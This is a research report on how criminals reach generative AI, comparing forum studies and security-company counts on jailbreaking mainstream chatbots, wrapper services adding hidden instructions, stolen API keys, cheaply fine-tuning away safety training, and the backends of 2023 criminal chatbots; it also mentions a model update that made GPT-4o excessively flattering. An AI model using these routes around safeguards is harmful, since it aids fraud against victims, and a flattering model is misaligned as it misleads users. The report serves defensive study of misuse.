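# What underground markets show about where generative AI misuse comes from

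## What does it mean to ask where AI misuse comes from?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of existing material and produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Most of its use is lawful, but criminals also use it to write scam messages in languages they barely speak, invent faces for dating profiles and copy voices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well-documented misuse, but adds that systematic data on how common such misuse is remains limited.

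In this report, asking where AI misuse comes from means asking what route the offender took to reach the model, rather than who the offender was or what country they were in. Names like WormGPT, a chatbot that its sellers advertised to criminals in 2023, suggest a separate supply of AI built by criminals for criminals, but an offender could also open an ordinary ChatGPT account and ask for help. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how AI companies deliver their models and how the underground market sells things.

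### How a model reaches its user

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections between simple processing units, and training adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. A language model uses its weights to continue a text, an image model uses them to turn a description into a picture, and a voice model uses them to read a script aloud, often imitating the voice in a short recording.

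Most people never have a copy of that file. When someone types into ChatGPT, the request goes to computers that OpenAI controls, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Many image and voice generators work the same way. Programmers can also use an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The software identifies itself with an API key, a secret code that the provider also uses to determine whom to bill. A closed model is one that people can reach only in these ways, because the developer keeps the weights.

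A company that controls access to a model can try to prevent abuse with guardrails: training the model to refuse certain requests, running separate filters over inputs and outputs, checking who its customers are, and closing suspicious accounts. A compliant provider is a company that serves models under a usage policy and takes steps to enforce it, even if the enforcement works poorly.

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets a model to answer what its guardrails should block, for instance by framing the request as role-play. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure is for skilled attackers, though, and someone who makes ten attempts on one account also gives the provider ten chances to notice.

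An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what this changes. Users can switch off external filters, and no one can check customers, watch for abuse or enforce a policy from a central point. The developer also cannot withdraw the model. OpenAI reverted to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made it excessively flattering. The company cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

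The model's trained refusal behaviour survives the download because it sits in the weights, but it is cheap to remove. The usual method is fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of new examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. It also cites one that stripped protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, so the weakness is not limited to open-weight models, although the developer of a closed model can shut the service. Few offenders would need to remove safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable them. An uncensored model is one with little or no refusal behaviour, whether it never had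 any or lost it later.

### A market that sells crime as a service

Very few cybercriminals build their own tools, and that was true long before chatbots. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace the change from the 1980s, when a small number of fairly skilled hobbyists broke into networks with programs they had written themselves. Later, some began selling tools. The tools were hard to use, so a side trade developed in helping buyers configure them, and eventually producers found it more profitable to sell access and support together than to sell the tool. Under this model, called crime-as-a-service, the buyer pays a fee and someone else does the technical part.

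Tycoon 2FA shows how ordinary the arrangement looks. It was a subscription kit for phishing, which means tricking people with fake messages or websites into handing over passwords or money. According to The Hacker News, its sellers offered it on the messaging apps Telegram and Signal from $120, and it had been linked to 64,000 attacks by the time police and security companies dismantled it in March 2026. Other services supply more basic tools, such as phone numbers. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly review of cybercrime, describes a Latvian group that rented out numbers from 40,000 SIM cards. Customers used the numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts.

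Buyers and sellers meet on open forums, closed forums and dark-web marketplaces. Almost anyone can register on an open forum. Two of these, Cracked and Nulled, had more than 10 million users between them and served as both discussion boards and shops until police took them down in January 2025, according to Albanian Daily News' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Two Largest Cybercrime Forums in the World*. Closed forums admit people only by invitation or after vetting. Dark-web marketplaces, which users reach through anonymity software such as Tor, work more like online stores. Europol finds that these marketplaces now close sooner, and that trade is splitting across smaller sites that specialise in, for example, stolen card data or ways to bypass one-time passwords.

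Telegram also carries an enormous volume of cybercrime discussion. For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, the criminologists Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) worked with a monitoring company that in November 2025 was collecting from 170 forums, 29 marketplaces and more than 87,000 Telegram cybercrime channels. Researchers know most about the open forums because these are the easiest to read. Hughes and colleagues concede that their data misses invitation-only groups and anyone who does business in private. A competent fraud gang that avoids attention may not appear in any of these sources.

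AI entered the market in the same form. A criminal AI service is a chatbot or generator marketed to offenders, also called "dark AI", a "malicious LLM" (large language model) or a "Malla". *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of these services, describes how they are usually sold. The seller chooses a backend model, which produces the answers, makes it available through a website or a platform that hosts chatbots, and advertises on forums and marketplaces. The buyer pays at a storefront and sends requests through a chat window or an API. The name on the storefront may have nothing to do with the backend model.

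### The routes, and who can see along them

The simplest way to misuse a chatbot is to make a request that looks harmless from one's own account. A fake letter from a bank can be, word for word, what a real bank's staff might ask a chatbot to draft, so the model has no reason to refuse. The AI company can read the exchange and close the account, but it can't tell from the request that the letter is meant for a stolen address list. It has to infer intent from patterns across many requests or wait for a tip.

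A jailbreak makes the same account easier to spot. The offender has to disguise a request that the guardrails forbid, perhaps several times, which can leave odd prompts and repeated refusals in the company's records. The company can ban the user and also change the model or its filters so that the jailbreak stops working for everyone. Offenders know that someone may be reading their chats. Dupont and colleagues quote a member of the XSS forum who advised others to treat every new chat as a summons to the police station.

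Some offenders use a stolen or resold account instead. *AI in the underground*, from the security company Sophos, describes forum sellers offering brokered API keys and "unlimited" access to several AI models. The AI company still sees every request, but under the wrong name. The owner of a stolen account may notice a strange bill and cancel the key. If the account is closed, the offender has to pay roughly the price of another one to continue.

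A wrapper is a service that passes its customers' requests to someone else's model, usually with hidden instructions added. Where that model is closed, the AI company sees all the customers' traffic combined under the operator's keys. If the company recognises the pattern and revokes those keys, every customer loses the service, at least until the operator finds new ones. The operator can also see what each customer types, and customers have noticed this. Dupont and colleagues found forum members who worried that criminal AI services might be police traps or might steal from their own users.

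The same storefront can run on an open-weight model. The operator then sees all of the use and the model's developer sees none of it, though the company that rents out the servers can switch them off if it learns what they are for. But many ordinary businesses host open-weight models and sell access through an API. If the wrapper's operator buys from a compliant one, that provider has a customer record and a key it can revoke, much as the maker of a closed model would.

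When an offender runs an open-weight model on his own machine, nobody else can stop the misuse while it happens, although police may find evidence if they seize the computer. The last people who could have prevented it were the developer, before release, and perhaps the website that hosted the download. Self-hosting takes more work than using a commercial model and gives worse results. One XSS member told others that it would never give them "even 1%" of what commercial models offer. That is surely an exaggeration, since the *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, but those open-weight models also need powerful hardware. On another forum, a user offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up suitable models.

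The last case is a model trained for crime, which is what many people imagine when they hear "criminal AI". Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Hughes and colleagues judge that essentially nobody in the underground has the means to do frontier development. When a forum user asked how long it would take to train a malware-writing model on a single gaming graphics card, one answer was months to years. Fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model is far more realistic. Europol describes criminals tailoring models with malware samples and guides to running fraud schemes. Whoever runs the resulting model, whether the offender or a seller, is the one who can see how it is used and shut it down.

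### Maker, operator and refusal

Much confusion about these routes comes from treating three separate facts as one: who made the model, who runs it, and whether it refuses. "Open" is often taken to mean "uncensored", and it doesn't. A member of BreachForums quoted by Dupont and colleagues recommended running the Chinese model DeepSeek offline "with no moral constraints". Running it offline does remove the company's monitoring and any filters on its servers, but whatever refusals the developer trained into the weights are still there. Hughes and colleagues found forum users trading jailbreaks for offline models, which would be pointless if offline models never refused. (These jailbreaks have the attraction of lasting, since no company can patch a copy on someone's hard drive.)

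A closed model, which stays under its maker's full control, can also be uncensored and refuse very little. Hughes and colleagues give the example of the image generator in Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In early 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. They needed no special skill or download, because the product had very few restrictions.

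A finished scam email contains little evidence of where it came from. In an invented example, a fraudster wants to pose as a timber supplier and get a building firm to pay its next invoice into his account. He needs a short email saying that the supplier has changed banks, with the new account details and an apology for the inconvenience.

He could open a chatbot account in his own name and ask for a polite note about new bank details. Real suppliers send such notes all the time, so the model writes one. The AI company then has a record of the request under his account, but it looks like thousands of others.

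Or he could subscribe to a criminal AI service and say bluntly that he wants to fool an accounts clerk. The service is a wrapper that adds hidden instructions to his request and forwards it to a closed model, which returns the same email. This time the AI company records the request under the wrapper operator's key and has no record of the fraudster. The operator knows him only by a username and a cryptocurrency payment.

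Or he could run an open-weight model on his laptop, get the same email again, and leave no record anywhere else.

The clerk who opens the message and a detective who reads it later see the same words in each case. Even learning who made the model might not reveal the route. OpenAI publishes open-weight models and also sells access to closed ones, so an OpenAI model could have written all three emails, though OpenAI had a chance to intervene in only two. Each route's share of fraud is also hard to estimate because the text rarely shows which route was used, so the evidence has to come from accounts, servers, payments and seized machines.

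If most misuse runs through compliant providers, directly or behind a wrapper, then better guardrails and account checks can reach most of it, and restricting open-weight releases would do little about current fraud. If offenders mostly run downloaded models, or would switch to them once accounts became riskier (called displacement), those safeguards reach much less misuse, and the decision whether to release weights matters more. A release cannot be undone because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, the risks of released weights spread irreversibly and their safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

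## Which AI tools do offenders discuss on criminal forums?

Forum members often name the AI product they are using, selling or complaining about, so their posts are an obvious place to look for evidence about routes. Two academic teams have studied these posts in detail, and several security companies published their own counts or reviews in 2026. Most of those who made the comparison found offenders more interested in mainstream AI products than in chatbots built for crime. They disagree about how fast that interest is growing and whether offenders have started to move to open-weight models.

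### Names in 163 threads

Dupont and colleagues used posts collected by Flare Systems, the monitoring company that employs one of them. They asked the company's generative AI search tool how people discuss AI and its malicious uses, and it returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. After checking a machine-written summary of each thread, they kept 163, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums.

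The researchers discarded almost 99% of what the tool found, which they attributed to three rules. They excluded threads about making pornography or intimate images without consent, which came mainly from low-level forums; threads about AI that would supposedly pick winning crypto investments, because these looked like scams aimed at gullible criminals; and posts that merely listed free AI tools, sometimes 500 at a time. These rules are sensible for studying how an innovation spreads among hackers. As a measure of misuse generally, though, the count probably understates the role of open-weight models because of the first rule, since people often alter image models on their own computers.

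Most of the remaining threads came from the five busiest forums, which supplied 135, including 49 from XSS. In about 40% of threads, nobody showed technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use, while 32% involved people who seemed able to build AI systems.

The researchers then labelled the threads by theme, and one thread could carry several labels. The most frequent theme, at 24.4% of all labels, was using legal mainstream AI for crime. It consisted of jailbreaking (12.8%), advice on getting the most out of commercial models (8.8%), and ways of getting subscriptions without paying full price (2.8%). The market for criminal AI tools followed with 22.8% of labels. Counted by thread, 61 of the 163 (37%) discussed legal products and 50 (31%) discussed criminal ones.

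The legal products that came up most often in those 61 threads were these:

| Product | Threads naming it | Share of the 61 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 | 52.5% | closed |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 27.9% | open-weight, also offered as an app |
| Claude | 12 | 19.7% | closed |
| Grok | 11 | 18.0% | closed in the version a member praised |
| Llama | 6 | 9.8% | open-weight |
| Gemini | 6 | 9.8% | closed |
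| Mistral | 5 | 8.2% | mostly open-weight |
| Hugging Face | 3 | 4.9% | website for sharing models |
| Manus AI | 3 | 4.9% | hosted AI agent |
| WhiteRabbitNeo | 3 | 4.9% | open-weight, for security testing |

The table has 92 mentions, excluding Hugging Face and Manus, which are not models. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini account for 61, and the open-weight families (DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and WhiteRabbitNeo) for the other 31, or about a third.

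Open-weight model families account for 31 of the 92 mentions, but people can use these models through a company's service as well as run them themselves. The mentions therefore don't show that a third of offenders run their own models. More than half of the 31 are of DeepSeek, whose maker runs its own app and API. The company can read requests sent that way, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. Some members recommended running DeepSeek offline, but a member of the Dread forum who boasted of coding several trojans and crypto-stealing programs "through deepseek" didn't indicate where the model was running. The other open-weight families have 14 mentions, or 15% of the 92, and Llama and Mistral models are also available through hosting companies.

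Which tools count as open is also arguable. Dupont and colleagues count Grok as open-source, which would raise the open share to 42 of 92, or 46%. But the member they quote praising Grok was using Grok 3, which people reached through its maker's own service. Two judgement calls can move the "open" share from 15% to 46%, and none of these figures measures self-hosting. A mention also doesn't always mean use, since Claude came up partly because members found it hard to jailbreak.

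The 50 threads about criminal products named 27 of them, of which only six came up more than twice:

| Product | Threads naming it | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 13 | 26% |
| FraudGPT | 9 | 18% |
| DarkGPT | 8 | 16% |
| ChaosGPT | 3 | 6% |
| GhostGPT | 3 | 6% |
| SpamGPT | 3 | 6% |

ChatGPT alone has more mentions than the top three here combined, and several of the quoted threads about criminal products are only questions. One person asked whether anyone had tried FraudGPT yet. Another had read news stories about GhostGPT, could not find it, and wondered if it existed. A third was looking for DarkGPT, and another member replied that it sounded like marketing for newbies. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes countless copycats trading on the WormGPT name, so those 13 threads may not all be about the same product.

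Dupont and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in their study. The search tool may have missed threads written in slang, particularly in languages other than English, although a separate evaluation put its accuracy at 96%. Some of the "offenders" are surely undercover police or security analysts, who have to post regularly to keep their cover. People who know something valuable may also keep it to themselves, which would leave mostly common knowledge on the forums.

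### The 97.3% labelled "other"

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". If any post matched, they included the whole thread. They then dropped everything from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads running up to 10 December 2025. Some of these have little to do with AI, because "model" is also a common word on forums where people sell photographs of women for romance scams.

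To get an overview, researchers used a topic model to group forum threads by similarity of meaning. It formed 122 groups, 11 of which concerned AI. One covered WormGPT and jailbreaks, and others covered the resale of OpenAI credit, coding assistants and fears about jobs. Several were about filling websites with machine-written articles to catch search traffic. No AI topic passed 100 threads in a month. However, the model leaves a thread ungrouped if it has too few similar ones, and a check against six boards devoted to AI found that it had left out 43.7% of their threads, so its output is a better guide to trends than to totals.

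The team also read 3,203 threads by hand. They picked 300 at random and 300 from across the topics. The other 2,603 came from a classifier, a language model that they ran on their own machines and told to give every thread one of five labels. Four labels covered "vibe coding" or "vibe hacking", which means describing a program in plain words and letting an AI write it. These applied if someone had used the technique, discussed it, changed their working habits because of it, or got past an obstacle with its help. The fifth label, "other", went to 95,292 threads, or 97.3%.

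The 97.3% measures how rare talk of AI-assisted coding was in a set of threads that the keyword search had partly filled with irrelevant ones. It does not mean that 97.3% of threads show no use of AI. If a romance scammer explained at length how ChatGPT writes his messages to widowers, the correct label for his thread under those instructions would be "other", because he isn't programming.

Hughes and colleagues report that about a fifth of the threads the classifier selected were irrelevant, and that it got the finer labels wrong almost every time. The selected threads alone gave what they call a "wholly misleading" picture, because much more common uses of language models appeared in the random threads but never in the selected ones.

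ChatGPT came up in more threads than any other product the researchers searched for. WormGPT came up in short bursts, never in more than about 25 threads at a time. Discussion of criminal AI services has declined since early 2024, and talk of jailbreaking mainstream models has largely replaced it. Even when discussion of these services peaked, forum members mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or reported that the code did not work. The researchers found no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with one of these services.

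Discussion of a tool can decline while people keep using it. Posts about automated article-writing peaked soon after ChatGPT appeared and then fell steadily. Hughes and colleagues suspect that people had shared methods that worked and had nothing left to ask. Article-writers reported successes while they were still discussing their methods, but customers of criminal AI services did not, so the same explanation is less convincing for those services.

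Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data may miss closed groups, private deals, and communities that have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. They argue that an effective technique would still have left traces, because someone would be selling guides and tools for it. This argument is fair for malware but weaker for the simplest misuse of a chatbot, since nobody needs to buy a guide to ask for a polite letter. People post when they have a problem or something to sell, so a fraudster whose first request succeeds has no reason to post. Forum counts therefore probably overstate the share of misuse that involves jailbreaks and criminal products, and understate the share that comes from plain requests by ordinary accounts.

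### How useful forum members think AI is

In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, scepticism about AI's value was as common as advice on using commercial models (8.8% each). Sceptics complained that AI writes code full of mistakes, invents functions that do not exist and loses track of complicated tasks, which one XSS member compared to "handing a toddler a power tool". Some refused to use it out of pride. Asked for the craziest thing he had done with AI, a Dread member replied that he had ignored it completely and did not need a crutch. One programmer argued that malware demands new ideas, which a system trained on old code cannot supply, but admitted that he might just be trying to protect his job. A member of a French-language forum called AI "a huge time saver" for someone with a bit of experience, and found it frightening to imagine beginners having it.

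Hughes and colleagues found that AI helped members who could already program, mostly with routine tasks and often for legal jobs or hobbies. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Beginners benefited much less because they didn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell which part had broken. They still found it easier to use a script someone else had written. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with DeepSeek's help, another replied that threat analysts would have little work to do if this was the next generation of malware.

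The Russian security company BI.ZONE got a similar result when it tested the uncensored models that forum members discuss most. Its *Dark AI* (2026) reports that none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. The best scripts were well structured, but crucial parts were broken. They could save an experienced attacker time, but a novice would get stuck.

Dupont and colleagues found forum members more inventive about scams than about malware. Members discussed rehearsing a con on a chatbot, feeding arguments to call-centre staff while the victim is on the line, and varying the wording of spam to get past filters. Most fraud does not depend on working code, and a clumsy sentence in a scam email is less likely to ruin it than a wrong line in a program. In the archive that Hughes and colleagues read, a member who advised strongly against letting AI write code made an exception for people who didn't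 care about quality, adding that it "seems viable for phishing".

Most of the fraud that forum members described was small. They generated e-books, padded out websites and ran fake dating profiles, often for no more than a few hundred dollars a week, and still did much of the work by hand. Romance scammers said AI had also hurt their business, since people had grown suspicious of automated messages and some potential victims could now flirt with chatbots instead. One member estimated that if 5,000 people copied a popular scheme involving an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. Some members were enthusiastic about voice cloning, but members disagreed about how well it worked. When they discussed the use of faked voices and video in fraud against companies, they were mostly reacting to news stories. Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups commit this kind of fraud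 but don't discuss it on the forums, so the forums provide little evidence about better-organised fraud.

In June 2026, Sophos found a similar mixture of curiosity, untested claims and worry about work. Its researchers selected posts to illustrate the range, gave no totals and did not check whether the advertised tools worked. They thought sellers often used "AI" as a sales label. One seller offered an update that connected Cobalt Strike, a program for controlling hacked computers, to Claude. The researchers thought such additions mostly made existing methods more convenient. But they also saw more people offering to hire or partner with AI specialists since January 2026, which suggests more than idle interest. Recruiters who used to look for coders and smooth talkers were now also looking for prompt engineers.

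Sophos first examined forum opinion in November 2023. A year later, its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported that many members remained sceptical, though opinion had shifted slightly. The company's publications differ on how far offenders have adopted AI. The June post describes only a limited number as having added generative AI to their toolkits for deception, while the company's AI security report for the same year, Sophos (2026), describes AI-assisted social engineering as having gone "from experimental to operational". The report's evidence is advertisements for voice bots, romance-fraud personas and fake profile pictures. Advertisements show that people hope to sell these products, but evidence from buyers or victims is needed to show that they are in routine use.

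### What the security companies counted

The companies mostly agree with the academics about whether offenders prefer mainstream or purpose-built AI. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* concludes that most offenders want to get more out of existing models, because criminal ones cost too much to build and work too badly. In one Russian-language thread, someone asked why nobody had made a proper "AI hacker". Others replied that such a model would need to handle far more text at once than current ones can, would still make things up, and would cost more than criminals could raise. ReliaQuest published no counts, so readers cannot check how typical its examples are.

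BI.ZONE sorted more than 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram channels and found that over 77% were about getting around the restrictions of public models. Another 22% were about uncensored models, and about 1% were about using AI at every stage of an attack.

The 77% is far higher than the 12.8% that Dupont and colleagues recorded for jailbreaking, but the two figures have different denominators. Dupont and colleagues also had labels for doubts, job worries, advice and sales talk. BI.ZONE's three categories add up to about 100%, so they leave out members who think AI is useless or who get what they want from ChatGPT without a jailbreak. BI.ZONE's figures do show more than three times as much talk of jailbreaks as of uncensored models, but they don't measure how much misuse requires a jailbreak.

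The companies and the academics differ on the growth figures. Cynthia Kaiser, who leads ransomware research at the security company Halcyon, gave the most dramatic one at a London conference in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, her team analysed 4,000 entries along with 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five marketplaces, and saw posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools rise from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, an increase of more than 3,800%.

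BI.ZONE found a spike in jailbreak discussion between December 2025 and January 2026, which it linked to the release of several major models, so Halcyon's count of just 38 posts at the start of that period is suspiciously low. Halcyon may have been counting something narrower, or it may have added sources along the way. Kaiser also described Telegram bots that handle sales, customer service and order tracking automatically. If bots post the advertisements too, a few sellers can produce an enormous number of posts. Her description of what was for sale is more informative than the number of posts. She said jailbroken and stolen AI services made up the majority of offers, which fits the general preference for mainstream models.

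The largest count is in the *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from the intelligence company Flashpoint. Using language-processing software, Flashpoint identified more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for crime in the first half of 2026, or over 120,000 a day. Flare collects about 150,000 posts a day on all criminal subjects from every forum and marketplace it monitors, so Flashpoint's total can't consist mainly of forum discussion. Flashpoint says that Telegram carries most of the offers for crime-trained AI, and it describes heavy spamming there. A few months earlier, Channel Insider's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Surges 1,500%, Report Finds* (2026) had presented another Flashpoint report's findings about posts as a rise in cybercrime itself.

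Older figures conflict more directly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025), the intelligence firm KELA saw mentions of malicious AI tools triple in 2024, the same year Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of criminal AI services decline. KELA's sources include Telegram, where sellers can repeat an advertisement indefinitely, while Hughes and colleagues mostly read forum conversations, so advertising could have increased even as conversation declined. BI.ZONE reports that AI-assisted targeted attacks rose 93% in 2025 and then tripled in early 2026, but investigators can seldom tell from an attack whether AI was used.

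Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, tracked 16 forums from February to August 2026 and counted ordinary crime terms as well as AI terms, which gives its figures a proper point of comparison. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI discussion grew 45%, while mentions of phishing fell 8.5% and mentions of ransomware fell 49%, so busier forums alone don't explain the growth in AI discussion. Jailbreaking was still the biggest subject and grew by about three quarters. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell 8.7%, about as much as mentions of phishing, which looks like a slow decline. But such services have not disappeared. In September, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) described a new uncensored service for sale by subscription.

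A 45% rise in half a year is fast by most standards, but far below Halcyon's figure. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Benoît Dupont proposes monitoring the market another way, by tracking the share of underground sales listings that claim to use AI. Just adding another thousand Telegram channels to the collection would not inflate that share. It would rise only if sellers were really switching, though it would still measure how they market their products.

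Security companies have a reason to publish alarming numbers, as both academic teams note, but their reports are not uniformly alarming. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes sellers who already deploy AI tools and are becoming more commercially mature. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes AI as a productivity aid for routine work such as drafting phishing messages, and reports little interest in autonomous hacking. Check Point Research (2026) calls adoption "widespread but uneven".

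### Claude, and a possible move to open-weight models

The University of Edinburgh announced the study by Hughes and colleagues under the headline *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which fitted the data up to 2025. The team has since extended its sample to 10 July 2026, and the revised paper reports that mass adoption of Claude for programming began in January, much as it did in legitimate software companies.

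Forum members overwhelmingly used Claude for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and rarely for anything specific to crime. Newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results. A typical poster said he had finished a project with AI's help but complained that he couldn't make money from it. AI saved everyone time, but nobody could charge for it because freelance programming work was becoming scarcer and prices were falling. Scammers noticed the demand and began selling fake Claude upgrades to other members.

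The evidence for this period is weaker than for earlier years. The extended search produced 175,290 threads, about 77,000 more than the sample taken seven months earlier, but the paper does not separate new discussion from fuller collection. Of the 575 threads the researchers read, 548 were selected by a classifier designed to find discussion of AI-assisted coding, so the topic would feature heavily in them regardless of how common it was on the forums. But a plain keyword count, which does not depend on the classifier, also shows mentions of Claude rising rapidly in early 2026, so the shift is probably real, though its share of all AI use is unknown.

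Several companies also saw interest in open-weight models grow in the same months. ReliaQuest thinks offenders' lasting preference is shifting towards uncensored ones, including versions of Qwen and Mistral. These are less capable than the leading closed models, but they behave predictably and nobody can end the session. Some threads exist only to list and rank them. One Russian-speaking member complained that GPT models had become more censored with every update until they were unusable for him. Bitsight recorded a sharp rise in mentions of DeepSeek and of GLM, another Chinese open-weight family, and found members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranking models by how readily they comply with requests. Hughes and colleagues say the forums turned towards jailbreaks for offline models some time after late 2024.

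Interest in open-weight models is growing, but that doesn't show how many people run them at home. Pogorelec also describes a reseller that offered GLM by the token at about a twentieth of the official price. Its customers would be using someone else's server, yet anyone counting mentions of "GLM" would group them with people who had bought their own graphics cards to run it.

Flashpoint goes further than the others and claims that offenders now run customised models mostly on private machines, so they need public forums less and defenders see less of what they do. That may be happening, but a drop in forum discussion can't confirm it, because offenders would also post less if they had lost interest or were getting what they needed from an ordinary account. Flashpoint also says in the same report that most malicious AI development happens in closely vetted forums and encrypted channels where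 offenders collaborate and trade, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they no longer need one another.

Records from offenders' own computers are better evidence than anything they post, and Cisco's security research group, Talos, has obtained some. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses logs of prompts from attackers' machines that were running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. These attackers were using mainstream products for their attacks. The analysis covers cloud-based AI, so it would miss anyone who used only local models.

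## What was inside the first criminal chatbots, sold in 2023?

Finding out which model a criminal chatbot runs on requires obtaining the product and examining it. Lin and colleagues at Indiana University did this for the chatbots offered to criminals in 2023, and their study, first posted in January 2024, is still the most thorough examination of such services. Models and guardrails have since changed considerably, as Hughes and colleagues point out, so the study describes an earlier period. But the popular idea of "criminal AI" dates from the summer of 2023, and so do the product names that Dupont and colleagues still found at the top of forum discussions in 2025.

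### From 13,353 listings to nine chatbots

The team searched nine underground marketplaces and forums, including Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums, for 145 phrases connected with language models. The search covered the period from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 12 October 2023 and returned 13,353 listings. The researchers first sorted these with GPT-4, then checked the results by hand. They found 25 listings, fewer than one in 500, that advertised a language model for criminal use. One seller had posted 11 of them. After grouping the repeats, the researchers counted 14 services from 11 sellers.

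The earliest service, CodeGPT, appeared on Hack Forums in April 2023. The number of listed services rose from two to 12 in July and August. Sellers were clearly watching one another, since Evil-GPT was advertised as the best alternative to WormGPT, and WolfGPT was advertised in a similar way.

The researchers asked each seller for a free trial copy and offered to pay if they couldn't get one. They obtained nine services, two free and seven bought. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing, although the websites had promised to email access as soon as the cryptocurrency payment went through. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when they asked how well it worked and refused to deal with them. They never obtained DarkBARD either. Forum users had similar complaints about WormGPT, and warned that FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD were scams.

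Some of these products may never have existed. In *Hype vs. Reality*, an August 2023 Trend Micro report, Sancho and Ciancaglini followed a Telegram channel that began offering FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT in late July. The person behind it claimed to be only a reseller and to have more than 3,000 successful users, but all the offers disappeared within weeks. They argued that a dedicated team would need months to develop one custom model, so four at once was very unlikely. They found advertisements and demonstration videos but no proof that any of the products worked. Their best guess was that the services, if real, passed requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts.

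### Which models produced the answers

The models behind four of the nine were easy to identify. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which showed that they used OpenAI's API to call Davinci-003 and Davinci-002, two of the company's older models. XXXGPT, whose seller claimed to have a team of five experts, had a demonstration copy on Poe, Quora's platform where people can publish their own chatbots. Its page on Poe listed the model as GPT-3.5, which also ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The researchers inspected the traffic between their browser and BadGPT and found that it also used GPT-3.5.

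The evidence for three others was less direct. EscapeGPT's traffic contained a label for GPT-3.5 and another that referred to a jailbreak. According to its chat page, DarkGPT ran on Davinci-003. FreedomGPT advertised a model called Liberty, but the download link led to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a derivative of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Sellers can use any label they like, so the researchers wanted a check that did not depend on the sellers' claims.

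The researchers built a classifier, a program that predicts which of six models wrote a given answer. The candidates were GPT-3.5, the two Davinci models, Luna, and two other open-weight models, GPT-J and Pygmalion-13B. The researchers took 20 requests for malicious code from sellers' advertisements and put each one to every candidate six times at each of 21 "temperature" settings, which control how random the choice of words is. Six of the 15,120 queries failed, leaving 15,114 answers. The researchers used software to convert the wording and code of each answer into numbers, then trained a neural network to recognize which patterns went with which model.

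The researchers tested the classifier by repeatedly training it on four-fifths of the answers and trying it on the rest. Its precision and recall were both 0.87. Precision is the share of answers attributed to a model that came from that model, and recall is the share of a model's answers that the classifier attributed to that model. The classifier then matched EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, DarkGPT to Davinci-003 and FreedomGPT to Luna.

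On its own this would be fairly weak evidence. The classifier always had to choose one of its six candidates, so it would have given a wrong answer for any service running on GPT-4 or Claude. But its choice matched the earlier clue in all three cases, and random guesses among six models would do that only once in 216 attempts. These are the seven services for which the paper identifies a backend model:

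| Service | Backend model | Access to the model | Researchers' label for the model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | closed (OpenAI) | censored | network traffic |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | closed (OpenAI) | censored | hosting page |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | closed (OpenAI) | censored | network traffic, classifier |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | closed (OpenAI) | uncensored | own chat page, classifier |
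| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | closed (OpenAI) | uncensored | source code |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | closed (OpenAI) | uncensored | source code |
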